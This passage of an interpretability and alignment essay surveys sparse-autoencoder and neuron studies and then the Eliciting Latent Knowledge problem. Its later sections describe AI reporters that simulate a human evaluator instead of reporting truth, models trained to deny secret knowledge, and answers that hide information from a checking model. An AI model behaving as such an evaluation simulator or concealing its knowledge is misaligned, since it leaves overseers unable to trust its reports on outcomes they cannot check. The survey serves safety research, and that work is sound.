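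Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary only divides existing categories more finely. They trained eight autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some additions made the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations worse, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information. Others improved it, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. The 1,536-feature dictionary had 657 features with no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure". A larger dictionary can contain new categories as well as finer versions of old ones, and a person's awareness can grow in the same two ways.

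A larger dictionary can also combine features from a smaller one. Suppose a small dictionary has three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary may instead have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one. These nine features are the common refinement of the colours and the shapes.

The penalty on activity causes this. Suppose the directions for "fish alive" and "water clear" have length 1 and are at right angles, and the penalty is the sum of the activities. Representing a photograph of living fish in clear water then takes an activity of 1 from each feature, for a total of 2. A single feature for "alive and clear", also of length 1 and pointing halfway between the two directions, can represent the same photograph with an activity of 1.41. A network that represents fish and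 water separately could therefore appear to use the four cells of the common refinement as its concepts because of how the researcher trained the autoencoder.

To see whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they leave out much of what the features contain. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible concepts, and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task.

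A broad feature may also develop gaps as the dictionary gains more specific features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions a feature for words starting with L that can stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. If a "living fish" feature had the same gap for trout, an AI that protected whatever activated that feature would not protect trout.

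### Different runs, different features

Even with the size fixed, two training runs produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles).

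By this standard, only 42% of 32,768 features were shared for the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for the larger Llama 3 8B. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other run. Many of these had clear descriptions, so a modeller who trains one autoencoder will probably miss some concepts that another would have found. The dictionaries became more alike with longer training and less alike with more features. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the newer type used for these figures.

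Gerasimov and colleagues examined what the missing features have in common. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and found that an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because they compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries. Most features reappeared either in nearly all the other runs or in hardly any. Removing some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

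This is reassuring for anyone who wants to find human values in a network, since values are unlikely to depend on punctuation. However, a rare but important concept could also be unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues found, too, that unstable features differ less than they seem to. Individually they don't reappear, but together they cover much the same region of the space of activations in every run. Suppose one run finds separate features for fish, water and birds, while another finds the three mixtures

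*a* = (2, 2, −1)/3, *b* = (2, −1, 2)/3, *c* = (−1, 2, 2)/3

where the numbers in each list refer to fish, water and birds. No feature in the first dictionary has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so a threshold of 0.7 finds no matches at all. Yet the fish feature is exactly (2*a* + 2*b* − *c*)/3. If we ignore the rule that activities can't be negative, a utility of 10 times the fish feature becomes 6.67 times the first mixture, plus 6.67 times the second, minus 3.33 times the third. Utilities of this simple additive kind survive the change of dictionary, although nobody reading the second dictionary would find an entry called "fish".

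Features with similar directions may not have similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test on the network's output, as well as how many have similar directions. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. It remains open whether a feature that passes would get the same name in both dictionaries.

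*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) uses a different method, which gives another set of categories. It builds features from groups of units that tend to be active together. In three families of language models, these features steered behaviour better than those of sparse autoencoders, and they also matched concepts people recognise. Since several different dictionaries of features can make sense to people, a modeller can't tell which one is right by checking that its entries make sense.

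### Reading single neurons

Early work on interpretability tried to read a network's *neurons*, its single units, directly, without building a dictionary. But some neurons responded to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neuron for unrelated concepts when they have more concepts to represent than neurons, and turned to autoencoders to separate them.

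Several papers from 2026 challenge that conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that most neurons have an understandable job. Preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. About 90% of these cases had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

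Cammarata thinks some neurons only look incoherent, because they developed in small steps during training. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also trained an image network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. The small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If this is typical, larger networks roughly subdivide the categories of smaller ones, and it should be possible to translate from the larger to the smaller by merging categories. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

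The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons predict which passages activate them. Given a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from a random one 95% of the time. Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in a larger Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

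That still leaves many neurons to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and counted the neurons each model had to keep for every *token* (a word or part of a word). In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person could understand each of those neurons and still be unable to follow how they combine in a single decision. The count doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, which is about what each neuron means. inneratom-ai hasn't tested that yet.

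A neuron's meaning also depends on whether it is judged by the inputs that activate it or by its effects on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. These subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". When judged by their effects, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Effects seem the better guide for comparing preferences, since an agent's choices depend on what its categories do.

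When people already have a concept and can label examples of it, a trained classifier is usually still the better tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers are not close to translating everything in a large model into human concepts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly to decompose networks completely into understandable parts, has shifted towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

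### Concepts people don't have

Some of an AI's categories may have no human name because no human has ever drawn the distinction. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such categories in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero chose with worse ones it considered and rejected, and searched for a sparse direction in its activations along which the chosen lines scored higher. They kept a direction only if it passed two tests. First, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to learn from example positions to choose the stronger version's moves in new ones, which showed that the concept could be taught. Second, the direction had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which suggested that the concept was new to people.

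Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried a second set based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set. Four players are too few to measure the size of the benefit, and finding AlphaZero's move doesn't prove that a player has formed AlphaZero's category. Still, the study is the best evidence so far that experts can learn something from a machine's concepts without having words for them.

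Chess makes this easier than most subjects because the grandmasters and AlphaZero both play to win. A player who doesn't understand why AlphaZero values a position can check whether it leads to victory. There would be no such check if the river AI preferred a category of river unfamiliar to people. A person could learn to recognise those rivers but would still have to decide whether they are good.

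Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose giving such concepts names. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they argue that people and machines divide the world differently, so they need new words to communicate. Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of the intended concept. The word works if including it in a request reliably produces answers that show the concept. Their first examples were modest, such as a word that controlled the length of answers.

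*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), a follow-up with Tafjord, asked models to explain their new words in ordinary language, then tested each explanation by substituting it for the word in a request. Some explanations worked even though they made little sense to people. They contained "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept but affect the model in the same way. An AI's definition of its own category can therefore be accurate for the AI but useless or misleading to a person. The new words also came from examples that people had selected, so the method has done more to teach models human concepts than to teach people the models' concepts.

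### Comparing whole systems of concepts

Matching concepts one at a time ignores how they relate to each other. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) compares a model's mistakes with a human hierarchy of categories, such as one that places trout and carp under "fish". The method takes the probabilities the model assigns to the most specific categories, adds them up at each higher level, and measures how much of the model's uncertainty disappears.

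Suppose a model is equally unsure whether a photograph shows a trout or a carp. It has 1 bit of uncertainty about the species and none about whether the photograph shows a fish, so its confusion fits the human hierarchy. If it is equally unsure between a trout and a piece of driftwood, it has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the photograph shows a fish at all, and it is probably grouping things by something other than what people call fish. The method helps test whether two agents could at least agree after merging some cells. But people supply the hierarchy in advance, so the method can show that a model's categories cut across the human ones, but not what the model's categories are.

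A person and an AI could instead work out their differences in conversation. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) describe a client who asks an AI to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The client imagines bold shapes and little text, while the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. They represent each side's understanding of a task as a *frame*, which lists the attributes that matter, the preferred value of each, how the attributes depend on one another, which combinations are allowed, and which attributes take priority. Two frames can differ in any of these respects.

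This separates disagreements that a shared word would hide. If someone asks the river AI to "keep the river healthy" and the person's frame includes fish but the AI's doesn't, the person and the AI differ in their attributes. If both frames include fish but the AI gives them a low priority, the person and the AI differ in their weights. The first difference calls for adding a category and the second for changing a value.

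The repair consists of *moves*, such as giving a counterexample, splitting an attribute into parts or changing a priority. For example, suppose a teacher finds that an AI writes quiz questions about the wrong parts of a text. The AI could show what it treats as signs of importance, such as how often a name appears. The teacher would remove that attribute, ask what a student must understand to solve a new problem, and give more weight to causes. The process ends when the remaining differences between their frames no longer matter for the task.

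Subramonyam and colleagues constructed these dialogues by reinterpreting problems reported with existing systems, and have not tested whether the dialogues work. They also don't assume that the frame an AI displays matches its internal state. A possible mismatch may be acceptable for a poster, because the client can look at the result, but it is a serious weakness where the displayed frame is the only evidence of what the AI is about to do.

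### Value concepts

All of these methods work most easily on things like fish, cars and chess moves. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied probes to ten value concepts, including equality, integrity, courage, curiosity and discipline, to test whether a language model that encodes a value in general discussions also recognises it in particular events and uses it in decisions. A model might define curiosity as a desire to learn, for instance, but fail to recognise it in a story about children who spend hours deciphering an old diary.

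For each value, the researchers used 800 short passages of abstract discussion, half about the value and half about something else. GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. The researchers then trained linear probes on 90% of the passages, each predicting these scores from the activations of a single layer, and kept the layer whose probe best predicted the scores in the remaining passages. They did this for six open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters.

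The probes carried over from abstract to concrete text. In all six models, the probe for a value gave higher scores to stories and decisions involving that value than to those involving the other nine values. So the models don't keep the general idea of a value such as equality entirely separate from its instances, which a person would want to know before stating a preference in terms of equality.

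It is less clear whether this is the *human* concept of equality. GPT-4o both scored the words and wrote the sentences behind the passages, and Zhang and colleagues checked the probes against outside ratings from three other language models. Language models resemble one another more than they resemble people in what they associate with abstract words, so agreement among them is weak evidence about people. A check with human ratings would be easy to add.

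Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect behaviour. They *steered* each model by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to its activations:

*x* → *x* + *α* · *k* · *w*

where *α* is the strength and *k* adjusts for the length of *w*. Raising *α* made the models more likely to judge an event relevant to the value and to choose the option that favoured it, and lowering *α* did the opposite. Steering had no significant effect on judgments about the abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors, but there is a simpler explanation, which their own analysis partly supports. Nearly all the abstract passages were clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, leaving little room for change, whereas the researchers had removed the clear-cut cases from the concrete tests.

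The steering results show that an AI's choices can depend on the direction the probe found, which brings us closer to the values it holds. But they don't show how much weight the AI normally gives the value. Suppose a school can divide a prize equally or give it to the pupils who followed the rules. A person and an AI may both recognise that equality favours the first option and discipline the second, but still choose differently because they trade the two off at different rates. Comparing the steering strengths needed to change the AI's choice wouldn't reveal its rate, since *α* has no natural unit and the two directions may need different scaling. The modeller would have to vary the size of the prize and the seriousness of the offences, and see where the AI and the person each switch their choice.

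A dictionary helps the modeller choose those cases. If it shows that the river AI distinguishes wild fish from fish bred in a hatchery, the modeller can offer projects that differ only in that respect and find out which the AI prefers. The person would then have to learn about hatcheries and form a preference before the modeller could compare it with the AI's.

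## Checking a translation where people cannot see the outcome

People can test a translation of an AI's concepts only on outcomes they can judge for themselves, but they need it mainly for outcomes they can't. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this difficulty into a research problem, usually called ELK. The problem is how to train an AI to report what it knows, including facts that people cannot observe.

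Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The AI carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But the predictor couldn't predict such a video without representing the theft or tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

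People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would answer those cases correctly. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond and reports that. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two give the same answer whenever the person would be right.

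### Four translations of 100 cases

Suppose the river AI now has underwater sensors and can distinguish all four combinations of living or dead fish and clear or murky water. The person sees only the surface, and assumes that the fish are alive if the water is clear. The reporter trains on the person's labels for 100 past projects, of which 50 left living fish in clear water and 50 left dead fish in murky water, so all the labels are correct.

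A translation of "fish alive" has to say yes or no for each of the AI's four cells, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible translations. The training cases settle two cells and leave two open, so four translations fit the data perfectly:

| Cell in the AI's model | Training cases | Direct translator | Human simulator | Yes if either | Yes only if both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alive, clear | 50 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
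| alive, murky | 0 | yes | no | yes | no |
| dead, clear | 0 | no | yes | yes | no |
| dead, murky | 50 | no | no | no | no |

A million more cases of the same two kinds would not eliminate any of the translations that fit. If the AI's model had ten cells that never occurred in training, 1,024 translations would fit.

The direct translator and the human simulator first disagree when a contractor uses the algae-killing chemical and leaves dead fish in clear water. The person sees clear water and thinks the human simulator is right. If the person labelled such cases for the training data, training would favour the human simulator. With five among the 100, the direct translator would score 95 and the human simulator would still score 100.

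If the original 100 projects were a random sample of future ones, the person could be 95% confident that less than about 3% of future projects will fall in the two missing cells. But the sample provides very little evidence about projects that the AI designs later.

### The impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem formally using *causal influence diagrams*, networks whose arrows show which variables influence which others. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables stand for an agent's choices, and utility variables measure how well the agent does. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

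An agent's *observables* are the variables with arrows into its decision, and all other variables are *latent* for that agent. A variable can be observable for one agent and latent for another. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until 1846, when Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. His observation adds an arrow from Neptune to his decision. ELK concerns variables that are latent for the people asking the questions, whether or not the AI can observe them.

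In a diagram of the river, arrows run from the fish to the AI's sensors, from the sensors to the AI's answer, and from the water to the person's judgment. The reward depends on whether the answer matches the judgment, and no arrow runs from the fish to the judgment or the reward.

Friedl and colleagues then separate truthfulness from honesty. The answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is *truthful* if *Y* really equals *y*. It is *honest* if no other value is more probable in the agent's own model:

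P_A(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ P_A(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations) for every possible value *ŷ*

A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman gives an honest answer that is false. But if an agent is sufficiently capable and its observations determine the answer to a question, its answer is honest exactly when it is true. People can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, as long as they can tell which answers are true.

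The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that perform perfectly in training, it may produce an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept, instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a goal that gives a reward of 1 for the true answer with one that gives a reward of 1 for matching the evaluator. Both goals reward the same behaviour in training, so an agent with either goal performs perfectly there, but they reward different answers when the evaluator makes a mistake outside training.

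A companion theorem shows that if evaluators make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, *every* agent that performs perfectly is an evaluation simulator. The five mislabelled projects illustrate this. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer can still be its best guess about the truth.

The main theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A strategy is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how likely a strategy is to produce an evaluation simulator, and it wouldn't apply to developers who had good reason to think that training favours honesty. It does show that the reward can't give them that reason.

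It also assumes that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes and that questions ask only for the value of a variable. The companion theorem further requires that the agent's answers affect nothing but its reward and that its best policy depends on the circumstances, and even then it holds only for almost all diagrams. The most important assumption here is that the agent and the developers use the same variables and each question refers unambiguously to one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption it is unclear what an honest answer would be, since the question might correspond to nothing in the agent's model. So the difficulty arises even when two agents share all their categories, and different categories add to it.

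Friedl and colleagues suggest three approaches but offer no solution. Developers could train the AI with feedback based on evidence from inside it as well as on its behaviour. Researchers could study when honest behaviour carries over from easy questions to hard ones, and they could test methods on models that have deliberately hidden knowledge.

### Making people better judges

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible AI for which it would fail. The breaker's AI need not be likely, because the researchers want a strategy that works even in the worst case.

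One idea is to have the person who carried out a plan label the result. A contractor who secretly added the chemical knows that the fish are dead, and could supply correctly labelled cases of dead fish in clear water. This rules out a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that simulates an ideally careful person who checks for every trick that people know. That reporter would fail only when the AI used a trick that people couldn't understand.

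AI assistants could extend human understanding by helping people do science. The breaker replies that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any science people can follow, so the AI's model could remain better than theirs. The builder then suggests that people adopt whichever model predicts best. In the worst case, this model has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who used it could predict the video perfectly and still not know whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues call this *ontology mismatch*, and it is the problem that de Blanc's maps were meant to solve. They hope that people might recognise the right map when they saw it, but they have no procedure for recognising it.

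### Penalising the human simulator

If the training data can't distinguish the two reporters, training might still favour the direct translator for some other reason, such as simplicity. A human simulator has to model all of a person's reasoning, while a direct translator only has to locate the diamond. But the simulator's size depends only on the human model, whereas the translator may have to grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, even counting the people in a room could take a very complicated function.

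The river example shows that a preference for simplicity can favour the wrong reporter even in a tiny model. In the encoding used earlier, the AI represents the fish as 0.5 or −0.5 and the water as 1.5 or −1.5. To output 1 for "alive" and −1 for "dead", a reporter needs a weight of 2 if it reads the fish, but only 0.67 if it reads the water. A standard penalty on squared weights is therefore nine times as large for the direct translator, which reads the fish.

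Computation time looks more promising, because a direct translator can reuse the predictor's work while a human simulator has to go through the person's reasoning from scratch. This advantage disappears if that reasoning is easy in the training cases. Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that rely on the predictor's later results, since the predictor should compute what happens to the diamond before it computes the final video. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be is still undecided. A reporter can therefore finish sooner than a direct translator by outputting "safe" as soon as it can show that the diamond *is* safe or will *look* safe.

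In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the original report, offered prizes for further ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One family penalises reporters for abrupt changes in their answers. Suppose that, in a series of cases, a thief raises a screen showing a fake picture of the vault faster each time, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. At that point a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing in the vault has changed. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change in its state and a large one in the world, so the direct translator has to change its answers abruptly too.

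Another family of methods rewards a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task. The reporter could still give false answers and hide the useful information in its choice of words.

The counterexamples show that the remedies are not guaranteed to work, but the remedies could still work on a real network. Only experiments can show how often they do.

### Experiments with consistency

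Another remedy is to check whether a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. Simple logical checks can't distinguish the four translations of "fish alive", because under each one the fish count as dead exactly when they don't count as alive. More demanding checks compare answers across many situations, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter could learn to look consistent without being honest.

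Consistency may still work in practice if truth is an especially prominent concept in the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a language model label a set of statements without any human answers. Their method searches for the labels that maximise

*α* · Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labels) − (number of contradictions)

where *yᵢ* is the label of statement *xᵢ* and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, as it can if they all express one concept that it already has. The second part rules out solutions such as calling everything true.

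Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones in tests of mathematics and common misconceptions. The method correctly identified which of two blog posts a man had written 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people, so it can draw out an ability that human labels would not have taught. But it did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because it can find a concept that is prominent in the model but not one that only the person has in mind.

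The prominent concept may also be the wrong one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models under harder conditions. Some methods used no labels, and others trained on an easy task, such as comparing numbers, in the hope that the result would carry over. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them mainly by political leaning instead.

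A second test is closer to the river example, because one kind of outcome was missing from training. The methods had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on sets of examples that were 99% or 100% safe. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a random safe example ranked above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. The method trained on the easy task scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. No other method scored above 0.75.

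In a third test, the methods were about as confident about political value judgments as about arithmetic. A translator with this fault might report that a plan is good for the river as confidently as it reports that the fish are alive, even if the AI's model contains no settled answer about whether the plan is good for the river. Canavan and colleagues warn that people would not notice such failures in real use, because they would have no correct answers for comparison.

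In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) accept that feedback will be flawed and tell the model how flawed it is. They trained a small language model to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct, but gave it some reward for agreeing with wrong answers. Each problem came with a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, a kind the model had never seen before.

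The model then approved 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. However, three of the nine training runs did not produce this improvement. The method also requires someone to know how the feedback goes wrong. A person who has never suspected that clear water can hold dead fish wouldn't think to describe an evaluator who overlooks that possibility.

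### Evidence from inside the AI

An answer read from an AI's activations doesn't depend on what the AI says, but it still needs checking. Researchers often train probes to separate true statements from false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that such probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, and leaves open how they would perform on an AI that knows more than people do. In all 100 river projects, the facts and widely accepted beliefs agree.

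*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared falsehoods that people in a past era believed with other falsehoods. The direction that separated the two groups was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's direction, which suggests that a model may store "people believed this" separately from "this is true". The paper cautions that the truth probe might track how coherent or likely a statement is.

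For ELK, a probe should reveal what the model believes, even when the model is wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that probes trained on true and false statements could predict when a model would retract its own answers, which suggests that the probes detect something like belief. But *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answers and then applied it, unchanged, after the user replied. The probe's readings moved with the answer the model kept, so it may partly measure commitment to an answer.

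Testing these methods requires facts that somebody already knows. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines whether probes can recover a model's usual belief while the model plays a character who denies it. The researchers kept only questions that the model normally answers correctly. This makes sense because they need to know what the probe should find, but it limits the test to questions that people can answer.

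The same limit applies to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, in which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. They compared methods that read the model's activations with methods that used only its text. The most effective approach was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model complete it. Reading activations is therefore not always the best way to find out what information a model is using.

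A more ambitious approach uses a second language model to describe activations in ordinary words. According to *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), such descriptions can leave out information or add plausible details that the activations don't support. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes that the descriptions can reflect what the describing model has already learned. If that model has learned that fish usually thrive in clear water, it might add living fish to its description of a poisoned river, making the same mistake as the human simulator.

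The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using the reasons behind a prediction to distinguish cases where the predictor predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay. In the river example, the AI might usually predict clear water and a satisfied person because of living fish, but in an unusual case because of the chemical. A modeller could flag the unusual case without a label for it.

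Nobody can yet produce such explanations for a large network. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes a plan to find them automatically and use them to predict how a model will behave outside training, such as whether it tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

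### How far an agreement extends

Suppose the AI gives a utility of 1 to every outcome that its reporter describes as "fish alive" and 0 to the rest. On the 100 training projects, these utilities match the person's perfectly whichever of the four translations the reporter uses. When all four cells are weighted equally, the correlation between the AI's utilities and the person's is 1 for the direct translator, 0 for the human simulator and 0.58 for each of the other two. The training projects establish that the person and the AI agree about living fish in clear water and dead fish in murky water, but not whether they agree about the other two cells.

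The person can extend the agreement by learning to check more outcomes. Each new cell the person can check halves the number of translations that fit, so reliable fish counts from both missing cells would leave only the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them. An AI that searches for plans that look good is also searching for plans that fool the sensors, so people would have to keep adding sensors.

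Anyone who claims that a person and an AI agree about outcomes people cannot check is relying on an added assumption and should state it. One possible assumption is that training favours direct translators, which requires evidence about how similar systems generalise. Another is that "fish alive" is a natural latent, but that would guarantee only that a correct translation exists, not that the reporter uses it.

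Or they might assume that future projects will resemble past ones. Misjudged projects would then be rare. As with an approximate natural latent, though, this guarantee fails once the AI chooses the projects itself.
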